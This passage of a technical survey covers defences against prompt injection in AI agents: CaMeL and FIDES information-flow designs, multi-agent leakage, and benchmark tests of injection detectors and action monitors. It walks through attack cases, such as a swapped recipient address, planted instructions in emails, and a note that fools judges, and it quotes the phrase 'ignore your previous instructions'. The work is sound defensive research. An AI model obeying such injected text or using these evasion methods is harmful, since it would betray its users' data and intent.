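Tymshare's attacker was a customer with some authority of his own to hand over, but the author of an injection isn't the agent's user and should have no authority over the agent. This suggests a stricter rule for agents, under which text from strangers may supply values, such as a date or a name, but may not determine which actions the agent takes.

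### How confined programs leak

Limiting what a program can change does not stop it from revealing what it has read. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considers a customer who gives private data to someone else's program. The program could write the data to a file in its owner's directory, or remember it until the owner next runs the program. It could hide a few bits in the bill, since the owner gets a copy. It could also alternate between heavy and light use of the computer, so that another program could read the data by measuring how fast the machine runs. Lampson calls this last method a covert channel, because nobody intended it to carry information.

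Lampson considers it impractical to prevent leaks through other programs by banning all calls to them. He instead lets a confined program call another program only if the customer trusts that program or it is also confined. The customer must control whatever goes into the remaining channels, including the bill.

Agents have similar channels, such as the emails they send and the web addresses they request. An outsider who can see which tools an agent calls, and in what order, may also learn something.

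Lampson separates leaks from the simpler problem of a program that doesn't do its job properly. He sees no general technical solution to the simpler problem except certifying the program, but he points out that a dissatisfied customer at least has the wrong output as evidence. A false summary is also evidence of this kind, but only if the user checks it.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes the Dual LLM pattern, a design he had proposed two years earlier that divides an agent's work between two models. A privileged model has the tools and receives the user's request, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into variables. The privileged model can use a variable by name, for example to display a summary to the user, without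 seeing its contents.

An injection can't give orders to a model that never reads it, but it can still change the contents of a variable. Google DeepMind's paper on CaMeL, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), points out this flaw and adds a way to deal with it. The name is short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning". Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the mechanism in detail. It works as follows:

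1. The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a program for the whole task in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter runs this program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value in a set format, such as an email address.
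4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it, and keeps track of which values depend on which others.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is an ordinary function that receives the tool, the arguments and their tags, and either allows the call or denies it with a reason.

CaMeL's developers call its tags capabilities, but a capability in Hardy's sense is something a program holds and uses to act. CaMeL's tags are attached to data, and a policy determines what they permit. This is closer to information-flow control, a security technique from the 1970s that labels data and restricts where it can go. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, classes CaMeL and FIDES as information-flow control, and concludes that unsafe behaviour can come from what influenced an action as well as from what a text contains.

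CaMeL's policy check is a form of action-conditioned assessment because it examines a pending call. Unlike a monitor built on a language model, it decides with ordinary code and doesn't evaluate whether any text looks suspicious.

### Sending Bob a document

The CaMeL paper uses the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The user adds that the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the name of the document. A simplified version of the program might be:

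```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
doc_name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(doc_name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The tags might then look like this.

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | The notes file | Everyone with access to the notes |
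| `doc_name`, `address` | The notes file, through the quarantined model | Everyone with access to the notes |
| `document` | The user's drive, chosen by a name from the notes | Everyone the user has shared the document with |

Suppose an attacker edits the notes to add an instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. The instruction has no effect, because the privileged model finished writing the program before the notes were opened, and the program has no step that forwards the inbox.

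A cleverer attacker replaces Bob's address with their own. The quarantined model returns the false address, and the program continues as planned. Under the Dual LLM pattern, the document would go to the attacker. In CaMeL, a policy can require that the recipient already have permission to read the document. The attacker doesn't, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user to approve it.

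This policy also stops some legitimate emails. If the user has never shared the document with Bob, his real address fails the same check. Both addresses come from the same notes, so the interpreter can't distinguish them by provenance and the user has to decide. The interpreter can help by showing the address and the file it came from.

The attacker could instead leave the address alone and replace the document's name with that of another file Bob is allowed to read. Every check would pass, and Bob would receive the wrong document.

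### FIDES: labels for trust and secrecy

CaMeL has to write the whole program in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft in which the model chooses one step at a time, as agents usually do. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other records whether it is secret or, in a more detailed version, who may read it.

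The labels follow fixed rules when the agent combines data. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one document, and Bob, Cara and Dan may read another, only Bob and Cara may read a text based on both. Trust works the other way round, since everyone who could write to either document could have influenced the result. In symbols, for a text *z* that draws on *x* and *y*,

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*) and writers(*z*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*).

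It is difficult to tell which parts of a prompt influenced a model's answer, so FIDES assumes that all of them did. As a result, a single untrusted email in the conversation would make every later action untrusted. Other researchers have tried to find out which inputs mattered, for instance by running the model again on only some of them, but the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that repeated runs slow agents down considerably.

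FIDES avoids most of the problem by hiding data. If a tool result has a stricter label than the conversation so far, the program stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Suppose the user asks the agent to summarise the three newest emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The agent fetches the emails, has a quarantined model summarise them, and sends the summary without reading the emails itself. An injection in the emails can distort the summary but can't change who receives it.

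Before each tool call, FIDES can enforce two policies. An action with serious consequences is allowed only if untrusted data did not influence it, and information can be sent only to people with permission to read it. Developers can relax the first policy for particular arguments, as in the Slack example, where the recipient must be trusted but the message text need not be.

The model sometimes needs the contents of a variable to choose its next step. It can open the variable, but the conversation then becomes untrusted and some tools stop working. It can also query the quarantined model and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options. A policy can treat such answers more leniently, because one bit is too little to contain an instruction.

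### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Without policies, 152 injection attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 succeeded against FIDES. With policies, none succeeded against either. However, the labels were unusually good because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so no attack could arrive through data marked as trusted. A company that labels its own data can't do the same for future attacks because it doesn't know which fields they will use.

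The next table gives the percentage of harmless tasks the agents completed when there was no attack.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office software | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel booking | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The policies cut the ordinary agent's average from about 84% to 42%. This loss comes from false alarms, even though the policies never judge a text. FIDES recovers part of the loss by hiding data, which raises the average to 50%. FIDES does worse than the ordinary agent on travel tasks, where the policies allow most tools to run on untrusted data and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger model from the same period, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent grew from 8 points to 16.

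CaMeL's results depend heavily on who ran the test and which model they used. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 of AgentDojo's attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for its own defence.

Newer models seem to work better with CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that an agent completes by delegating to four specialised agents. One of the researchers also co-wrote the CaMeL paper. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Its success depended partly on the researchers first adding the exact format of the results to each tool's description, because the privileged model has to write code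 that handles tool results it hasn't seen.

CaMeL also uses more compute. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL was much slower than defences that filter text or adjust the prompt.

The overhead rises further when the agent operates a computer through its screen, because the program has to allow for many things that might appear there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports about 456,000 output tokens for CaMeL on 17 such tasks, compared with 13,000 for an undefended agent. The defended agent had up to five attempts at each task, which may explain part of the difference.

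AgentDojo's security results are good evidence for planning before reading untrusted text, but the benchmark barely tests the tags and policies that protect against a false address for Bob. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies on a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, and attacks succeeded only 0.2% of the time. Costa and colleagues tested a simple agent that hid every untrusted tool result and enforced no policies, and it carried out no injections. Most attacks in AgentDojo are meant to make the agent take an extra action, and they fail if the injected text can't reach the model that chooses actions.

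### Agents that call other agents

The remaining 0.2% of attacks came from where one agent hands work to another. In an example from Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. A coordinating agent gets the data from a database agent and passes a summary to a notification agent. CaMeL protects each of the three agents. An injection in the database contains an instruction to send the same data to an outside email address.

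The database agent and the coordinator follow their programs as planned. But the coordinator includes the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treats that request as its user's words. The notification agent's privileged model therefore reads the injection and writes a program with an extra step that emails the data to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any hierarchy of two or more agents can fail this way as soon as one tool returns untrusted data, if the agents can include tool results in their requests to each other. Protecting each agent separately is therefore not enough. Lampson's rule for confined programs likewise extends a program's restrictions to every untrusted program it calls.

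The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into a message and a set of variables. The interpreter refuses any message that depends on a tool result, so data derived from tool results must be passed in the variables. The receiving agent's privileged model can't read the variables, which keep their tags. In 949 test cases per model, multi-CaMeL had the following attack success rates.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL for each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
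|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered the completion rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. The zero for GPT-5.5 without any defence is probably due more to the attacks, which are old and don't adapt to the model, than to the model itself. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that adaptive attackers have broken every leading model in large tests.

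Developers can also reduce the loss of utility by giving sensitive tools to dedicated agents. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found this by analysing different arrangements of agents, without running any language model.

### What the guarantees cover

CaMeL guarantees that the agent's tool calls stay within the program that the privileged model wrote from the user's request, and that each call complies with the policies. If the program has branches, untrusted data can affect which one runs, but it can't add new ones. These guarantees hold even if the attacker's text fools the quarantined model.

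Willison considers this a major advantage over detectors. He argues that catching 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. His argument is good when one successful attack would do serious damage and attackers can keep trying, but weaker for an assistant whose worst mistake costs a few dollars.

The guarantees hold only if the user's request, the standing instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. If the user pastes a stranger's email into the request, the privileged model treats it as having the user's authority. The labels must also be correct, and the interpreter must have no bugs that let data lose its tags. Even then, as Costa and colleagues point out, a model can misunderstand an honest request and call the wrong tool without any attack.

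FIDES's guarantee about secrets is called explicit secrecy. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be any two states of the stored data that differ only in their secret parts, and let *g* be the combined effect of the tool calls the agent made. Explicit secrecy requires *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) to have the same public parts. Once the calls are fixed, then, the secrets don't affect what the public can see.

The definition doesn't cover what an observer can learn from which calls the agent makes. Suppose an agent posts "meeting moved" in a public channel only if a secret contract mentions a merger. The message contains no secret data, but anyone who knows the rule can tell whether the contract mentions a merger. The bill in Lampson's example leaks information in a similar way. Costa and colleagues decided against a stronger guarantee that would prevent such leaks, because an agent that had read anything secret could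 then use almost no tools with publicly visible effects.

### False text and wrong values

Neither system can ensure that what the user reads is true. An email can tell the quarantined model to return an empty summary, which the user will then see. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless by default, although a developer can add a policy for them. They also excluded attacks that only altered text when they counted successful injections against FIDES. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes with policies switched on, but Costa and colleagues judged that none was a real injection.

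The summary-only assistant therefore gains little from these designs, although the program could use the tags to show which parts of a summary depend on a stranger's email.

An attacker can cause a similar problem by giving wrong values to an agent that acts. In the example with Bob, the attacker could change which document he received. For the invoice-paying assistant, a policy of taking account numbers only from the supplier records would prevent payments to a new account, but an email could still overstate the amount owed to a genuine supplier.

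### Who writes the policies

Somebody has to write these rules for every tool and keep them up to date. The CaMeL paper, which Willison quotes, lists this as an important limitation, along with the risk that users tire of approving actions. Willison has worked on software security for two decades and still finds the permission settings of Amazon's cloud service hard to understand, so he doubts that ordinary users will manage. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies and gave the number of arbitrary choices involved as one reason.

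A rule can look sensible and still make the agent useless. One example rule from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids a payment if untrusted data influenced the recipient or the amount. An assistant that pays invoices received by email has to get the amount from the email, so this rule would block every payment.

CaMeL also detects a violation only when the program reaches the forbidden call. Nikolaou and colleagues describe an agent that investigates a security alert and then disconnects the affected computer, which requires approval. If the program has no approval step, the agent will complete a long investigation before the policy blocks the disconnection.

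CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks the program before it runs. It first converts the program into a diagram of possible states. A model checker, which is software that examines every path through such a diagram, then searches for any path that disconnects a computer without approval. If it finds one, the privileged model receives a description of that path and tries to repair the program. CaMeLoT can reject safe programs because it only approximates loops. It also doesn't check rules about particular values, such as whether an address belongs to Bob, so CaMeL checks those while the program runs.

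### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

An agent can plan before reading only if the plan doesn't depend on what it reads. Costa and colleagues define this formally. Let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the stored data is *d*. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for all possible data, or

⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible *d*.

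Forwarding the three newest emails to a colleague is data-independent because the same calls work whatever the emails contain. Completing today's tasks from a to-do list is data-dependent because the calls depend on what the list contains. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as data-dependent, including more than 40% of those in the banking and Slack environments but only 5% of those in the office environment.

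Restricted answers help with some of these tasks. If a user wants the assistant to create a calendar event whenever an email proposes a meeting, the quarantined model can answer yes or no, and the agent can then create the event without reading the email. But the number of bits in an answer is a poor measure of the harm it can do. An attacker needs only a "yes" to put an unwanted meeting in someone's calendar or get a false refund approved. The restriction prevents the attacker from choosing a new action but doesn't protect against misuse of the actions already available.

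Tasks are hardest when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a file. In several of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a document and do what it says, such as schedule a payment or update the user's details. FIDES deliberately blocks most of these tasks because the file is untrusted. If a developer marks the file as trusted, the agent can do the job, but it will also follow any instructions an attacker has added. The user has authorised some of the instructions in the file, and a label on the whole file can't show which ones, so a person or a model has to read them and decide.

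## Experiments on detectors that see only the incoming text

Of the ways to have a model read a stranger's text before an agent acts on it, context-free screening with a small classifier, or detector, takes the least compute. In October 2026, Liu tested fifteen of these detectors on the kind of text that agents receive. The best caught most of the injections with hardly any false alarms. But most did well only on text that resembled their training data, and nearly all of them missed injections that asked for something harmless.

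### How developers build and place a detector

A detector usually starts as a small pretrained language model that reads a whole text and outputs a score instead of a reply. Developers train it on thousands of labelled examples until injections score near 1 and harmless texts near 0. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Xiaogeng Liu (2024) used 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, most of them from 20 public datasets. (The test of fifteen detectors is by a different Liu, Zhuowen Liu.) They also used a language model to generate another 435 examples in formats such as CSV files, which attackers exploit but the datasets rarely included.

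Earlier detectors often reacted to single words. One flagged the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" because of the word "ignore". To find such words, Li and Liu ran every token in the model's vocabulary separately through their detector, later renamed *PIGuard*. They then added 1,000 harmless texts containing the wrongly flagged tokens to the training data and retrained the detector.

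When the detector rejects a tool result, Pydantic's agent framework removes the whole result, including any extra text that came with it. The framework's filter does not open linked images or documents, so it can't detect an instruction inside a picture. Many detectors can read only about 512 tokens at a time. For some of them, the program around the agent has to split a long text into segments and use the highest segment score.

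A detector is fast as well as easy to add to an existing agent. Dingeto explains in *Training a 22MB Prompt Injection Classifier* that the company StackOne wanted a filter that was smaller than 50 MB, took less than 30 milliseconds per tool result and sent no user data to an outside service. These requirements ruled out calling a large language model. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured about 44 milliseconds per text for Prompt Guard 2, Meta's free detector, and 3.9 seconds for GPT-5.5 acting as a judge, including network delays.

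A classifier also doesn't follow instructions. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, added a note to about 210 malicious texts saying that the content was verified as safe and that the answer should be "No". The note raised the share of attacks that a language-model judge missed from 71% to 81%. It lowered the share that Prompt Guard 2, a classifier, missed from 56% to 4%, presumably because the note itself looked like an attack.

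### Fifteen detectors on tool results

Developers mostly test detectors on collections of prompts, but inside an agent a detector reads calendar entries, transaction lists and confirmation messages. Liu replayed correct tool calls to obtain 339 harmless results from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench. To get injected results, Liu planted attacks in the simulated data, replayed the same calls, and labelled a result as injected if it differed from the clean version. Liu had first tried searching the results for the attack text, but AgentDojo breaks long lines in new places, so that method labelled every result containing one of the three main attacks as harmless.

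Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of its harmless results. With its default threshold, PIGuard flags 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless results. Since a task involves three or four results on average, PIGuard would block 59.8% of the tasks. In one blocked task, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. PIGuard gives the password tool's message, "Password updated.", the highest possible score of 1.00.

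On a mixed set of harmless and injected AgentDojo results, PIGuard catches 73.1% of injections at its default threshold but also flags 20.0% of harmless results. Raising the threshold until it flags only 1% of harmless results reduces the share of injections it catches to 2.1%, because a few harmless results score higher than almost all the attacks.

The table shows seven of the detectors and two language-model judges. Blocked tasks are reported at the default threshold, and injections caught are reported at a 1% false-positive rate.

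| Detector | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench tasks blocked | AgentDojo injections caught | τ-bench injections caught | BIPIA injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 20.9% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 80.3% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 67.7% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 28.9% | 6.7% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
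| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 1.6% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen judge | – | 9.0% | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama judge | – | 9.6% | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

A detector's rank on BIPIA is almost useless for predicting its rank on AgentDojo. The rank correlation is 0.01, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Even between the two agent benchmarks, the correlation is only 0.28, which could be chance with so few detectors.

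False alarms are more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between the agent benchmarks, so a team can learn something about them from a public agent benchmark, but not from ordinary prose. For example, ProtectAI v2 flags 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of the harmless results in AgentDojo and 66.9% of those in τ-bench.

### Why the form of the training text matters

PIGuard scores high on BIPIA because its training data includes 1,116 BIPIA inputs, with and without attacks, each a whole email, table or answer about code. The 95.1% in the table is for BIPIA attacks that were not in this data, but they came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of text. When Liu also included BIPIA's other attacks, many of which were in the training data, the rate rose only slightly, to 97.9%.

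A 2025 comparison from Mozilla.ai, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, found PIGuard effective on BIPIA's emails and tables. The comparison's harmless examples came from a different dataset, so a detector could score well partly by telling the two datasets apart.

Memorising attacks seems to help a detector much less than training on the right kind of text. PIGuard's training data also contains 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only inside short prompts. When Liu planted all 62 in τ-bench's product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the results containing an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of those containing a new one. The comparison is rough because only nine instructions were new, but it shows no sign that familiarity helps.

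Horizon-Labs's developers, by contrast, trained it on five public datasets of injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu found none of the attack texts from BIPIA, AgentDojo or InjecAgent in those datasets, yet Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks.

Layout accounts for part of the difference. AgentDojo's results list field names and values, which look different from most of the harmless texts in PIGuard's training data. When Liu removed the field names, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate stayed about the same. But with the threshold set for 1% false positives, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of injections.

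Only these two detectors had enough published data to check. Liu searched for exact copies, so reworded attacks could have gone unnoticed. Prompt Guard 2 also seems not to fit the pattern, since Meta doesn't mention training it on agent data, yet it catches more than half of the injections on both agent benchmarks and almost never raises a false alarm.

The wording of the attacks probably explains this. AgentDojo's attacks are explicit commands to the model, such as "ignore your previous instructions", which are the kind Prompt Guard 2 targets. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation for *Prompt Guard 2*, Meta dropped the first version's separate category for injections and concentrated on explicit attacks. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* reports that the larger version catches 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate in Meta's own test, compared with Liu's 10.4% on BIPIA. In a very small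 test, *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) found that Prompt Guard 2 flagged all three explicit jailbreak texts but none of the five examples of attack text or 19 larger test cases.

### Requests that sound harmless

One group of BIPIA's attacks consists of instructions to do an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of these in Liu's tests. The first version of Prompt Guard caught 39%, and every other detector and judge caught at most 20%.

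Biswas left such attacks out of his tests, reasoning that a detector is arguably right to give a low score to a request to recommend a book. The request is an injection only because the user didn't make it, and a detector can't tell that from the text alone. PIGuard probably recognises these cases because it has learned what BIPIA's emails and tables look like without an added sentence.

The hidden text in the supplier's email, which asked the assistant to describe invoice 2217 as approved, sounds as innocent as an unwanted book recommendation but could do more harm. Biswas tested detectors on similar instructions that change how a model answers, such as telling it to reply in another language or in code. He set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless standalone prompts, then planted the instructions in BIPIA's emails and tables. ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 each missed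 69% of the instructions, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 missed 97%. The thresholds also didn't carry over well to documents, and ProtectAI v2 flagged 40% of the harmless ones.

Biswas then varied the wording and the surroundings separately. ProtectAI v2 gave harmless-sounding instructions an average score of 0.523 when they stood alone, but 0.070 inside a document. Length did not explain the drop, because 600 characters of ordinary text around the instruction gave a score of 0.007, whereas the same amount of meaningless filler gave 0.600. Prompt Guard 2 reacted mainly to harmful wording, so it scored these instructions near zero even when they stood alone.

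When Biswas tried the injections on two small open models with no other defence, about four in ten succeeded. For the detectors ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2, the attacks they missed succeeded about as often as those they caught.

### Adding the user's request

If the missing information is the user's request, supplying it should help. Liu gave two general-purpose models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the user's request and one tool result, and asked whether the result tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. At a 1% false positive rate, the models caught 54% to 78% of the injections on the agent benchmarks. Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender, which didn't see the request, caught more on both benchmarks.

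This is only weak evidence against using context. The judges had no special training for the task, and Liu compressed both to run on less memory. Liu doesn't report testing the same judges without the request, so we can't tell how much seeing it helped. For the Llama judge on AgentDojo, the uncertainty range is 27% to 75%, because a few high-scoring harmless results determine the threshold.

Liu used a single set of instructions for the judges, but the wording can matter a great deal. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested four versions of a judge's instructions on about 10,000 texts. Detection of injections ranged from 11% to 93%, and false positives from 1.4% to 18.9%. Part of this difference is the usual trade-off between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms, but a developer who tries only one version can't tell where that version falls in the range.

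Sheltron, a small classifier, raised more false alarms when Liu added the user's goal. It would have blocked 85.0% of τ-bench's tasks with the goal and 6.7% without it.

Labelling the type of source had the opposite effect on Sheltron. When Liu labelled the τ-bench texts as tool results instead of "other", false positives fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. Sheltron's documented input includes this label but not the user's goal, so a small classifier may benefit only from context that its developers trained it to use. However, at 1% false positives on AgentDojo, detection was lower with the specific label (20.1%) than with the general one (30.3%).

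### Other tests at low false-positive rates

Lan and colleagues, at eBay, obtained much lower detection rates than Liu. They tested four detectors on 47,611 texts. At 1% false positives, the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 caught about 1% of the attacks, GPT-5.5 caught 8.4%, and Jev, a commercial model that outputs probabilities, caught 12.5%. The mixture of texts was unusually difficult, because BIPIA supplied 86% of the attacks and nearly all the harmless texts came from a benchmark that includes many made to resemble attacks. With an ordinary threshold, GPT-5.5 missed 17% of the attacks and flagged 13% of the harmless texts, so it could tell most attacks from harmless texts, but with more false alarms than most teams would accept.

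Lan and colleagues also tested a system in which a fast detector checked each text first and sent uncertain ones to GPT-5.5. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the system had to send on about 92% of the texts, and it still flagged more than 40% of the harmless ones. This result is partly due to GPT-5.5's threshold, which they set to avoid missing attacks. At that threshold, GPT-5.5 flagged 98.6% of the harmless texts in the set they used to choose it.

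Shire and Kim (2026) present that benchmark of harmless look-alikes in *PIDS-Bench*. They trained three classifiers and tested them on harmless texts about security topics from public sources. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. One classifier had an F1 score above 0.98 on its own test data but still flagged about a third of the public texts. No threshold for any of the three gave both an F1 score of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 10% or less on these texts. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on similar look-alikes, but not on the public texts.

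Detectors also make mistakes on long documents. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested them on papers to review, CVs, emails and code. Prompt Guard 2 caught nearly every attack but flagged between 41% and 95% of the harmless documents. Length alone can't fully explain these false alarms. A longer document gives a detector more chances to raise one, but at the rates Liu measured on short passages, a document would need 1,000 to 3,000 passages to trigger an alarm 95% of the time. Another detector, PIShield, raised no false alarms, but the share of attacks it missed ranged from 13% in code to 85% in emails.

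Some developers report far better results. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own product, reports an F1 score of 97.4% at a 1% false-positive rate on 12,111 texts from 16 public benchmarks. The vendor chose the threshold and measured the score on texts from the same benchmarks, so the result may not hold for new sources. In NeuralTrust's *Prompt Guard OSS Small* (2026), the company's own detector (unrelated to Meta's Prompt Guard) was 99% accurate on NeuralTrust's test data, but its false-positive rates on three outside datasets ranged from 34% to 83%. NeuralTrust advises users to reset the threshold using their own traffic.

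None of these tests used data from a working company. AgentDojo and τ-bench return tidy records from simulated tools, whereas real agents also read web pages and long documents. Liu's tests show that layout alone can change the number of false alarms. Liu also chose each 1% threshold on the same harmless results used in the test, which favours the detectors because a company has to choose its threshold in advance. The attacks were fixed, and attackers who adapt to a detector lower these detection rates.

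### Screening where tool results enter

Several developers now check tool results as they enter the agent's prompt. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, calls this design a "Tool-Result Boundary Gate" and includes it in an open-source toolkit. The toolkit's simplest check looks for known phrases. In a test on 8,276 attacks from three benchmarks, it caught about 92% of those that openly told the model to ignore its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of the subtler ones. Another check looks for sudden changes in writing style. It scored perfectly on the project's own synthetic examples, but in a new set of 50 business documents it caught none of the 30 that contained injections. Combining several checks raised detection on those documents to 73%.

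A detector that deletes whatever it flags can fail the user even when it flags correctly, because an email that contains an injection may also contain information the task needs. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, counts Meta's detector among the defences that have this problem.

A milder design uses the detector only to decide which texts get a second check that takes more compute. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that Anthropic already screens tool results with probes, and notes that a false alarm then leads to one extra check instead of a failed task. But an injection that the detector misses never reaches the second check, so the detector needs a low threshold. The compute saved depends on how many harmless texts the detector lets through without a second check.

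Even the developers of these detectors don't present them as a complete defence. In Sheltron's documentation, its developers describe the score as a signal for other systems that approve or refuse actions, and they tell users to enforce permissions at the point where the agent acts.

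## Experiments on monitors that see the request and the pending action

Unlike a text detector, a monitor that checks pending tool calls has access to what the user asked for and what the agent is about to do. In tests on AgentDojo, several of these monitors stopped nearly every attack. But an action can depend on outside text for good reasons. For example, an agent asked to pay Alice may have to look up her account number. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues found in *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) that monitors measuring this dependence often flag legitimate cases as attacks.

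### Comparing the call with the request

In the simplest design, which OpenAI's toolkit uses, a language model judges whether the pending call fits the user's request. If a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent requests both a weather lookup and a wire transfer of 1,000 to an unknown recipient, the check flags the transfer. It allows actions that reasonably help with the request, even clumsy ones. AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall toolkit, makes a similar comparison.

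OpenAI tested its check on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of which contained a problem. At a 1% false-positive rate, the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, caught 98.6% of the problems and typically took about 1.5 seconds. GPT-5 caught 99.8% in about four seconds, and the smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, caught none. The cases seem to have been easy. In one, the user asks for a meeting with a colleague and the agent also opens the user's bank accounts. The results are good evidence that a check can catch calls unrelated to the request, but much weaker evidence that it can catch a requested payment with only the account number wrong.

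### Finding the text behind a call

Other monitors try to find out what made the agent request the call. CausalArmor does this by removing parts of the prompt one at a time. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, run the test only before actions with serious effects, such as sending a message or writing a file. They define the influence of a part *X* of the prompt *C* on a call *Y* as

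Δ(*X*) = [log P(*Y* | *C*) − log P(*Y* | *C* without *X*)] / |*Y*|,

where |*Y*| is the length of the call in tokens. A part has a large influence if the call becomes much less likely without it. A small model computes these probabilities, because running the agent's own model many times costs more and some providers don't support it.

If any tool result has more influence than the user's request, a language model removes the instructions from that result. The program also blanks out the reasoning the agent has written since receiving the result, because it may already contain arguments for the attacker's action. The agent then tries again.

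Kim and colleagues report attack success near zero on AgentDojo, with utility close to that of an undefended agent. They also prove that an agent with *M* malicious actions available over *T* steps takes one of them with a probability of at most

*T* · *M* · e^−(β + γ).

Here β measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action without any outside text, and γ measures how strongly the cleaned text supports that action. With ten steps and five malicious actions, the limit is 1.7% if β + γ = 8, but 92% if β + γ = 4, which is too high to be reassuring. The proof also assumes that the cleaning works, which an attacker would try to prevent.

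*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tool results but rewrites them so that they no longer read like orders. A language model turns anything resembling a ready-made function call into prose, and turns "You should send the report" into a statement that the text says the report should be sent. A stricter setting also weakens any reasons the text gives. The program then runs the agent's current step again with the same past actions but the rewritten results. If the second run produces the same call, it goes ahead.

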